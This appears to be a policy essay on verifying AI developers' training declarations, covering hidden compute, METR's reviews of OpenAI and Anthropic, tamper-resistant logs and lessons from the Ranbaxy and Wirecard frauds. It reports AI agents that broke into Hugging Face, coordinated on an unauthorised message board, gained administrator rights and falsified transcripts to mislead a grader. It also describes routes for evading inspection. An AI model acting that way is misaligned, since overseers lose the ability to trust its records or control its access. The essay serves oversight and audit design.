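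The developer would have to smuggle new weights into the servers and rollouts out of them. The post estimates that a small model of 3 gigabytes could reach a server in about eight hours even over a very slow connection, and that trainers could tolerate the delay. To stop rollouts from leaving, inspectors could re-run a sample of the servers' answers and check that the declared model produced them. Current prototypes of this check leave about 1 percent of the output unexplained. The post suggests that the developer could hide only its most useful rollouts in that 1 percent, since most rollouts teach the model little.

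That last step may be too optimistic about what the cheater can do. INTELLECT-2 used about 18 percent of its FLOP for training, far more than the hidden 5 percent. The post cites evidence that results begin to suffer when the trainer keeps only a sixteenth of the rollouts (about 6 percent). Working within a 1 percent gap would probably slow training noticeably, but that might be good enough for a developer that only wants to turn an existing model into an agent.

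The post describes three stronger measures, any one of which would probably make such training impractical with today's methods. The first is to erase the servers' memory every few minutes. The second is to shrink the gap in the re-run check to below 0.01 percent. The third is for inspectors to re-run a sample of the declared answers, measure how much computation or memory they took, and confirm that the declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the servers' capacity. The post originally said it was doubtful that anyone could put these measures in place quickly, but a later note in it predicts working prototypes of some of them within months.

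The two sides disagree more about how soon the strong checks will be ready than about whether simple ones are enough. The bookkeeping measure looks difficult, because up to 12 percent of the time in the small experiments went unexplained even though nobody was hiding anything, and serving chips are idle for part of the day. An authority could require companies to fill that idle time with declared work, but the companies would be paying for electricity to produce nothing useful.

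Even a complete account of the declared chips would not reveal the hidden 5 percent. Finding the hidden chips would depend on tracking them from the factory, as Shavit proposes.

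## Logs shown to outside investigators: METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the records that could show what a chip was doing are on the developer's own computers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic showed some of theirs to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. METR took no payment for either review, though both companies gave it free use of their models. It did not examine whether training was agentic, but both reviews test how much outsiders can learn from a company's internal records.

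### What OpenAI's records could establish

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had used to communicate, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning of one agent. The message board copy had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts resemble the trajectories of a training run, although the agents were taking a cybersecurity test.

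The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not question the main model involved, an unreleased research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They did speak with nine OpenAI researchers.

They used these records to establish that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They attributed roughly 95 percent of the agents to the unreleased model and 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so they estimated the times to work out the order of events, then checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

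OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, so an agent that used the board without leaving those signs would have been missing. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had accessed the board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, but because many transcripts had gaps, the dataset contained only a little over 90 percent of that activity.

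An inspector of a training run could use the same method, checking whether entries from one record appear in another. If 100 randomly chosen entries all appear, the inspector can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent are missing, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The method can't find activity that left no trace in either record. Some agents also communicated through other channels, and the investigators could only estimate that these messages were a small minority of the total.

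### Records that the model falsified

The agents had made false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. They believed a grader would read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The false entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

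The investigators had a similar doubt about the message board. According to OpenAI, by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it, and the company copied the board on July 20. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed, and they had no transcripts from the last few days.

An inspector therefore has to consider that a developer might falsify a log to deceive an authority, and that a model in training might falsify one to get a higher reward, without the developer's knowledge. A trainer that records tool calls outside the sandbox, where the model can't reach the record, would help against falsification by the model.

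The investigators also had too much to read, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and used about $400,000 of credits. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. One instance left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two datasets. They found no case of the model lying to them but doubted that they would have noticed one.

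Speed was less of a problem. By the third visit, OpenAI let METR process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could read the million rollouts of 50,000 tokens in the compute example above in about two hours. An inspector would still need people to check the model's reading, and preferably a model from a different company.

### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI set the review period, June 26 to July 13. The company said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, but the review did not cover those incidents. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases. That would matter a great deal under a rule on agentic training, but the investigators could not pursue it. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model.

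The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the misbehavior came from specific reinforcement learning runs. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and the researchers would need deep access.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators stand by those conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

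### What Anthropic showed and what it redacted

METR's second review, of Anthropic, went deeper. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each domain, and test scores for unreleased models. An inspector looking for agentic training would want much of the same data.

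METR wanted to know whether progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

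Chip records helped to narrow down the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute, which an outsider without the internal figures could not have done.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions, and it added a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

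Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company prefers to show evidence to outsiders, who share their conclusions, rather than publish more. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, and notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the missing parts, but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He also endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

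Anthropic's reason for keeping recipes from competitors is fair, but it is a much weaker reason to keep them from a government inspector bound to secrecy. The public can't follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion, so it has to decide how far to trust METR.

### A public statement beside the private one

METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a more detailed private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

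Chan and Huamani report that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration, though the public statement may well have been correct, since 1.97 is less than 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but think the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

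A training declaration could mislead in the same way. A developer could truthfully write that "most" of its reinforcement learning used single answers when the share was 51 percent. Checking each sentence against the logs would not reveal the problem, so an inspector should also ask for the internal documents the declaration was based on.

### How the terms changed

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let an outside team work inside the company. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures, and could publish key findings without editorial control, including what access they were refused.

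*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms announced in October. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic compares the scheme to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

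These terms look stricter than those of the November assessment, which included a right to redact anything non-public. The difference is probably because work on that assessment began in August, before the new terms. METR needs an invitation to do these reviews, unlike bank examiners.

### The records an inspector of training would want

METR asked about agents' behavior and the pace of research. For a question about how a company trained a model, the most useful records are those its engineers produce in their ordinary work.

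| Record | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler entries | Who ran a job, on which machines, from when to when | The user chooses the job's name |
| Experiment-tracking runs | Measurements at each step, such as reward and turns per attempt | A researcher can turn tracking off or delete a run |
| Configuration files | Step limit, tools, tasks and learning rate | Someone can override a setting at launch |
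| Code commits | Each change to the training code, its author and its order | The author's computer supplies the date, and authors can rewrite the history |
| Checkpoint history | Saved weights in order | Developers delete old checkpoints to save space |
| Storage and access logs | Which account read or wrote each file, and when | Companies often keep them only briefly |

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, with one answer per question. It reports 1,000 updates on 512 chips from March 3 to 13. The configuration file limits each attempt to one turn. The experiment tracker lists 1,000 updates, about 100 a day, with an average of one turn per attempt. The storage system holds a checkpoint for every 50 updates. Every record up to March 13 supports the declaration.

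According to the scheduler, however, the job kept its chips until March 17, and those four extra days come to about 49,000 chip-hours. The storage system has three more checkpoints, numbered 1,050, 1,100 and 1,150, that are missing from the tracker. A March 12 commit in the code repository raises the turn limit from 1 to 80 and adds a program for starting sandboxes. The access log shows that the same account began reading a folder of container images on March 13. If the checkpoint numbers are right, the pace also fell to about 37 updates a day, possibly because each attempt had become much longer.

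Each of these could have an innocent explanation. The job may have frozen without releasing its chips, another project may have needed the code change, and the extra checkpoints may be copies of the last one. The inspector can test the last explanation by comparing the weights in checkpoints 1,000 and 1,150. If they differ, the model kept training after the declared end, and the inspector should ask for the trajectories from those four days. If the developer has deleted them, the other records are still good evidence of an undeclared stage, but they don't prove it was agentic.

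Comparing the records is most useful when different people control them. A researcher can delete a run from the tracker but usually can't alter the scheduler's database, which the cluster's administrators keep. Schedulers commonly number jobs in sequence, so a missing number suggests a deleted entry. If a company's management ordered staff to alter all of these records, the inspector would need one from outside the company, such as a cloud provider's bill.

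### A published log

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes far more about its Olmo models than commercial developers do. Besides the weights, it has released the training data, the code, many intermediate checkpoints and logs from its experiment tracker. An outsider can see how the model's prediction error fell during pre-training, match points in the logs to saved checkpoints, and repeat a short stretch of training to check whether the results match the logs.

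Even these records contain discrepancies, such as the mismatch Altaf found between the fine-tuned Olmo 2 1B and its supposed base model. Ai2 had no reason to hide the true base model. An authority should expect such mismatches in honest companies' files, and give the companies a chance to correct the record before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

The published logs also can't show whether Ai2 ran anything it did not publish. To check that, an outsider would need the scheduler's records for every cluster Ai2 used. Ai2 trained two versions of its first 7-billion-parameter model on different clusters, one with AMD chips and one with Nvidia chips, so records from only one cluster would have left out one version.

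### Signed records and the runs they miss

Ordinary logs are easy to edit, so some systems, such as Training Witnesses, sign their records. AIBoMGen, a prototype from January 2026, produces a signed bill of materials for each training job, listing the data, the software environment and the resulting model. The training platform writes the list, so the researcher who submits the job can't choose what goes into it.

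An attested pipeline also relies on hardware. A processor with security features measures the software it loads, then signs the measurement with a key the machine's operator can't read. If every stage of training produces such a statement, an inspector can compare the hashes of the weights between stages and notice a missing stage.

Neither kind of record shows what is in the files. The hash of a file named "mathematics" does not reveal whether it contains agent transcripts, so the inspector still has to read the file. For reinforcement learning, the platform would also have to sign the trajectories as the model produced them. A developer that owns the platform could change the software that writes the list, unless the hardware prevents this.

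The largest gap is runs that nobody logged. A researcher could start a job on another cluster or by logging in to a machine directly. If the resulting weights later go into a released model, the chain of hashes breaks and the inspector can ask why. But a model that the company only uses internally would not appear in the chain. It could generate transcripts to train the next product, and the signed record would list them as an ordinary dataset.

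The developer could also send the authority a hash of each day's scheduler log that night, which would make it harder to hide a run afterwards. A hash is 32 bytes, so a year of them would take about 12 kilobytes and reveal nothing about the jobs. If the authority later asked for the March log, it could confirm that nobody had edited it since the developer sent the hashes. A developer could still cheat, but would have to leave the job out of the log on the day it ran, before knowing whether anyone would ask.

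### Reading a recipe without taking it away

An inspector of these records would see most of a company's recipe, which is expensive to discover but easy to copy. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI removed some figures on transcript length to protect its intellectual property. A rule on agentic training would depend on such figures.

The simplest protection is for inspectors to read the files on site under supervision, as in METR's visits to OpenAI and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. This keeps the files in the building, but it makes the inspection slower and less independent, because the company supplies the computers, sees every question and decides how fast the work can go. Inspectors will also remember some of what they read, which may be enough to give away an important idea.

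A stricter method would use a secure room from which only an agreed answer can leave. The developer would load its logs onto an isolated computer, and a program approved by both sides would search them to answer a question such as whether any run with more than 20 tool calls per rollout changed the model's weights. Both sides would then watch the computer being erased. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so 30 answers would reveal at most 30 bits, far too little to contain a recipe. Nuclear disarmament researchers use the term "information barrier" for a similar device that measures a warhead and displays only whether it passed the test.

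In a secure room, the inspector can't follow up on a surprise. At OpenAI, the investigators first took the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Studying their first set of transcripts also showed them that it was too narrow. A fixed program agreed before the first visit would have searched that narrow set and returned an answer with no sign that anything was missing. A secure room therefore suits a question that inspectors already understand well, after someone has spent weeks reading similar logs in the ordinary way.

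Rival governments would have a further problem, because neither would trust a computer the other had brought. The developer's country would worry that the machine was secretly copying the logs, and the inspector's country would worry that someone had fixed the answer in advance. In a low-trust design, one side could supply ten identical machines and the other could choose nine to take apart and one to use. If one of the ten had a hidden modification, the chance of finding it would be 90 percent, and if two did, the inspection would be certain to find at least one. For this protection, the inspector needs expensive hardware and has to wait a long time for specialists to examine it.

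The secure room protects the recipe but doesn't ensure that the logs are real. The developer could load false logs, so the inspector would need hashes of the real ones from before the inspection, such as the nightly hashes. The room's program could compare the loaded files with those hashes and return no answer if they didn't match. Zero-knowledge proofs can't rule out false logs either, because a proof about a log doesn't show that the log is real.

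## Record-keeping rules from drug manufacturing and auditing: the Ranbaxy case

Drug regulators have dealt with false records for decades. Nobody can tell by looking at a tablet how much of the drug it contains or whether it will last until its expiry date, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on the manufacturer's own records. Ranbaxy, an Indian company that was one of the largest foreign suppliers of generic drugs to the United States, gave the FDA false records for years.

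### False dates and refrigerated samples

To set an expiry date, a drug maker stores samples at a fixed temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, such as after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. In a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive, the FDA (2009) described how the company had misreported these tests at its Paonta Sahib plant in northern India. Ranbaxy had done some tests several months after the dates it reported. It had also done some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, and reported them as months apart.

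In February 2006, inspectors found hundreds of samples in refrigerators, where drugs usually degrade more slowly than at room temperature. The logbooks did not list the refrigerated samples or explain why they were there. Ranbaxy could later give only estimates, from 2 to 201 days, of how long it had kept 67 of them cold.

Ranbaxy then audited its own data with a consultant. All 171 reports on 129 refrigerated samples had wrong test dates, and in 122 places the reported result differed from the raw data. In applications that the FDA had not yet approved, the audit found 2,257 errors in test dates alone. All 129 samples had passed, according to the audit, so the company could blame carelessness, but the date errors that the FDA described made late tests look on time, and careless mistakes would not all err in the same direction. An inspector who finds discrepancies in a training log could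 likewise check whether they all favor the developer.

Ranbaxy's corrections were also unreliable. The company gave the FDA corrected dates for two drugs in August 2006, then repeated the false dates in later annual reports. It submitted two corrected sets of reports on the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and only one set mentioned the refrigerator. Three employees had signed off on each. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, from January 2012, the company had in some cases submitted test data for which no samples existed.

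### Eight years from the tip to the plea

The falsehoods came out because an employee, Dinesh Thakur, reported them. He had managed project data at Ranbaxy's head office until April 2005. In *Testimony of Dinesh S Thakur* (Thakur, 2026), he told a US Senate committee that he went to the FDA that year and worked with it for eight years.

The FDA's *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008) gives the early chronology. The agency received the information in August 2005, inspected two plants in February 2006 and sent a warning letter that June. After two years of meetings and another round of inspections, it blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from the two plants in September 2008. It exempted one antiviral because no other company supplied the drug.

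At that briefing, officials said that every Ranbaxy product they had tested had met its specification, and that they were acting because of the manufacturing process. But The Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Stability Testing System Draws FDA GMP Warning Letter* (2006) reported that the FDA had found batches of an acne drug below their proper strength before the expiry date. IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million* reported that an FDA official confirmed in 2013 that some lots from Paonta Sahib had been defective.

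Ranbaxy knew of the problems before the FDA did. Outside consultants had warned it in 2003 and 2005 (Florence, Luce and colleagues, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, 2013). The company also refused to give the FDA audit reports by a consultant, Parexel, claiming legal privilege. In July 2008 the government asked a court to enforce subpoenas against both companies (FDA Law Blog, *FDA/DOJ Ranbaxy Investigation Bleeds Over to Capitol Hill*, 2008). Ranbaxy eventually handed over a summary, but it lost an application to sell an antibiotic because it withheld the full reports, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Parexel audit reports come under scrutiny thanks to Ranbaxy’s FDA lawsuit* (2015). An AI company could also claim privilege over a law firm's investigation of an undeclared run. Privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying business records, so an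 authority should ask for the logs themselves.

On May 13, 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, one for selling adulterated drugs, two for failing to file required reports and four for making false statements to the FDA. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* lists a $130 million fine, $20 million in forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. Fortune's *Dirty Medicine* (2013) notes that prosecutors charged no executives.

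Thakur received about $48.6 million of the civil settlement. US law allowed this because government health programs had paid for the drugs, so Ranbaxy had cheated the government by falsifying records. A developer that hid agentic training might have no government customers, so a rule on agents would need its own reward for engineers who report such runs.

### ALCOA, Part 11 and Annex 11

Inspectors judge drug records by a set of principles known as ALCOA. A record must be attributable to the person who made it, legible, contemporaneous (written down when the work happened), original and accurate. Each principle has an equivalent in a training run:

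| Principle | In a drug laboratory | In a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The analyst who ran the test signs for it | Each job and each change of settings belongs to one person's account, not a shared one |
| Legible | An inspector can read the entry years later | The developer keeps the vocabulary file that turns stored token numbers back into text |
| Contemporaneous | The analyst records the result during the test | The trainer logs each update as it happens, and the authority receives a hash that night |
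| Original | The laboratory keeps the instrument's raw file as well as the summary | The developer keeps whole trajectories as well as the average number of turns |
| Accurate | The reported figure matches the raw file | Rerunning the tests on a saved patch gives the logged reward |

Later versions of the list add that records must be complete. US manufacturing rules already require a laboratory to keep complete data from every test it uses to check a batch, so it can't run a test three times and keep only the best result. The equivalent for a training run would be to keep every rollout, including those the trainer discarded.

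This would take little storage. The million rollouts of 50,000 tokens in the compute example come to 50 billion tokens, or about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per token, a tenth of the size of one Kimi K2 checkpoint. Copies of the sandboxes would take more space.

The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11, in force since 1997, sets the conditions for using electronic records in place of paper. Companies must restrict access to their systems and give each person a unique electronic signature. They must also keep an audit trail, a computer-generated, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record. A change may not hide the earlier value. Under such a rule, if a researcher raised a turn limit from 1 to 80, the log would keep both numbers with the researcher's name and the time. It would also record the deletion of a run from an experiment tracker.

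Regulations other than Part 11 determine which records a company has to keep. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would enforce those regulations but be lenient about parts of Part 11, including audit trails, partly because companies had complained about the cost. If an AI authority copied only Part 11, the records it got would be well protected, but the developer would choose which ones to keep.

The EU's counterpart is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice. Under the 2011 version, companies should consider keeping an audit trail, depending on the risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a much longer draft for consultation. It would make audit trails compulsory wherever users can create, change or delete important data, and companies would have to keep them switched on and prevent users from editing them. The 2011 text applies until a replacement takes effect.

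### How inspectors find a deleted test

Many drug tests use a chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its ingredients and measures each one. Its software records every sample an analyst injects. An inspector can compare that list with the results the laboratory reported and ask about any injection without a reported result.

At Sun Pharma, the Indian company that later bought Ranbaxy, an analyst got a passing result for a raw material on February 11, 2012, then ran more samples the next day and deleted the files. Staff recalculated the deleted results at the inspectors' request and found that the samples had failed, according to the FDA's account quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Slams Sun Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd For Continued Violations At Plant*. The press report *Deleting Drug Tests* describes unofficial results that inspectors found in an obscure "default" folder of the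 laboratory software.

Impossible dates are another clue. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug and device regulation, describes a worksheet with two analysts' signatures dated July 29, 2011, two days before the quality department issued the form. A training log dated March 5 would fail the same test if its settings named a container image that was not built until March 9.

Inspectors also use records that someone else kept for another purpose. In its *Warning Letter* (2008) to Ranbaxy, the FDA compared equipment-cleaning records with the security log at the factory gate. In 14 cases, supervisors had signed the cleaning records but the gate log did not show them as present. Ranbaxy replied that the guards' handwritten log was never meant to be accurate, then cited the same log to show that one employee had been there on other days. Another employee had believed he could sign as a checker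 without being present, and had asked a colleague to bring him the records at another site.

For a training run, a cloud provider's bill or the sandbox provider's accounts could serve the same purpose as the gate log. A developer whose records conflict with one of these would probably argue, as Ranbaxy did, that nobody meant the outside record to be exact. The authority should therefore decide in advance which outside records count and how large a discrepancy needs an explanation.

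Comparing lists works less well for training runs than for drug tests, because a laboratory needs a good reason to repeat a failed test, while researchers routinely restart and delete training runs. A gap in the list of jobs is only a reason to ask whether the missing job changed the weights of a model the company later used.

### Certification, controls and penalties

Financial regulation puts more pressure on individuals. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if they do so willfully. An AI company's chief executive could certify that a declaration lists every run that changed the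 weights of a model or of its teachers, which would give them a strong reason to find out whether it does.

The Act also requires management to assess the company's internal controls each year, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls. A typical control is that the person who approves a payment can't also send it. At an AI company, the cluster could refuse to start any job without a registration number, and only a team outside research could issue the numbers. An auditor could test this by trying to start an unregistered job. The weak point, as in accounting, is that senior staff can override the control.

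Another section of the Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify records in order to obstruct a federal investigation. It isn't limited to listed companies, so prosecutors could plausibly use it against a developer that deleted trajectories to keep them from a federal agency, but not against one that deleted them every week to save space. To penalize routine deletion, an authority would first have to require developers to keep the records.

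Prosecutors have used other laws to punish drug companies for destroying records. Fresenius Kabi Oncology agreed to pay $50 million after its managers in India had staff delete spreadsheets and remove computers and papers before a 2013 inspection, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Fresenius Kabi pays $50M for destroying records ahead of FDA probe*. Nightly hashes of a developer's logs would reveal similar deletions.

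Thakur considers such penalties too rare to deter anyone. Apart from Ranbaxy, he knows of only one Indian drug company, Fresenius Kabi, that US authorities have fined over destroyed data in two decades. He thinks manufacturers treat the risk as a cost of doing business. He wants each foreign manufacturer to have an officer who lives in the United States and can be prosecuted there. The same requirement could apply to an AI company that sells its models in a country where it has no staff.

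Events after Ranbaxy's settlement with the FDA partly support him. In January 2012 the company agreed to hire outside auditors and set up an office of data reliability. Two years later, according to The Hindu, inspectors at its Toansa plant found that staff had retested failing samples until they passed and had not reported the failures. RAPS adds that staff could delete raw data files and remove all evidence of a test.

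But the response was much faster this time. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* dates the inspectors' findings to January 11, 2014, and the order that stopped the plant from supplying the US market to January 23. After the first tip, the FDA had taken three years to impose a ban. The settlement had let the agency stop production as soon as it found a violation, and that power seems to have mattered more than the company's new controls.

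### Wirecard and the bank that nobody asked

To check how much cash a company has, an auditor writes to its bank, which replies directly to the auditor. The check therefore does not rely on the company's own statements.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 when its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in accounts at two Philippine banks. The sum was about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Both banks said Wirecard was not a customer and the account documents were false, and the company filed for insolvency a week later. EY had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly about large sums Wirecard claimed to hold there, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000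 and barred it from taking on new listed clients and other public-interest companies for two years.

An inspector who accepts a developer's own export of its cloud bill is relying on the developer's evidence, as EY did with the screenshots. The inspector should write to the cloud provider for the chip-hours, to the sandbox provider for the number of sandboxes, and to any company that sold the developer access to a teacher model for the number of tokens. The inspector should also find a contact at each company without the developer's help, since one of the Philippine banks blamed a rogue employee for a false certificate.

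A bank has little reason to invent a customer's balance, because it would owe the money. A cloud provider similarly has little reason to leave hours off a bill, because it would not be paid for them. But some of the largest cloud companies own stakes in the AI developers they serve, and billing records are weaker evidence when the provider shares in the developer's profits.

When a developer owns its data centers, inspectors have no outside provider to ask, and an electricity company can't replace one. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, the 27,000 chip-hours of the worked example use about 35 megawatt-hours. A company running 10,000 chips uses about 114,000 megawatt-hours in a year, so the hidden run would add 0.03 percent to that total.

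### Retesting a tablet and testing a model

When a drug's records are in doubt, the FDA can test the drug without the company's help by measuring how much of the active ingredient a tablet contains and comparing the result with a published range. Thakur wants large buyers to test samples from countries with a history of false data, to provide evidence that doesn't come from manufacturers.

No such test shows that a model is an agent. An authority could measure how often a model succeeds at long tasks, but there is no agreed score at which a tool becomes an agent, and the score also depends on the software that runs the model. Models are easier to test than drugs in one respect, because a result for one copy of the weights applies to every exact copy, while a good tablet is only weak evidence about the next batch.

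Financial auditors also have the advantage of published standards, which specify such things as when a company may count a sale as revenue. Auditors certify only that a company's accounts fairly follow these standards, so two auditors with the same invoices should arrive at nearly the same figure. AI training has no agreed standards for what counts as a run, a step or a rollout, so two auditors could count a paused and resumed attempt differently.
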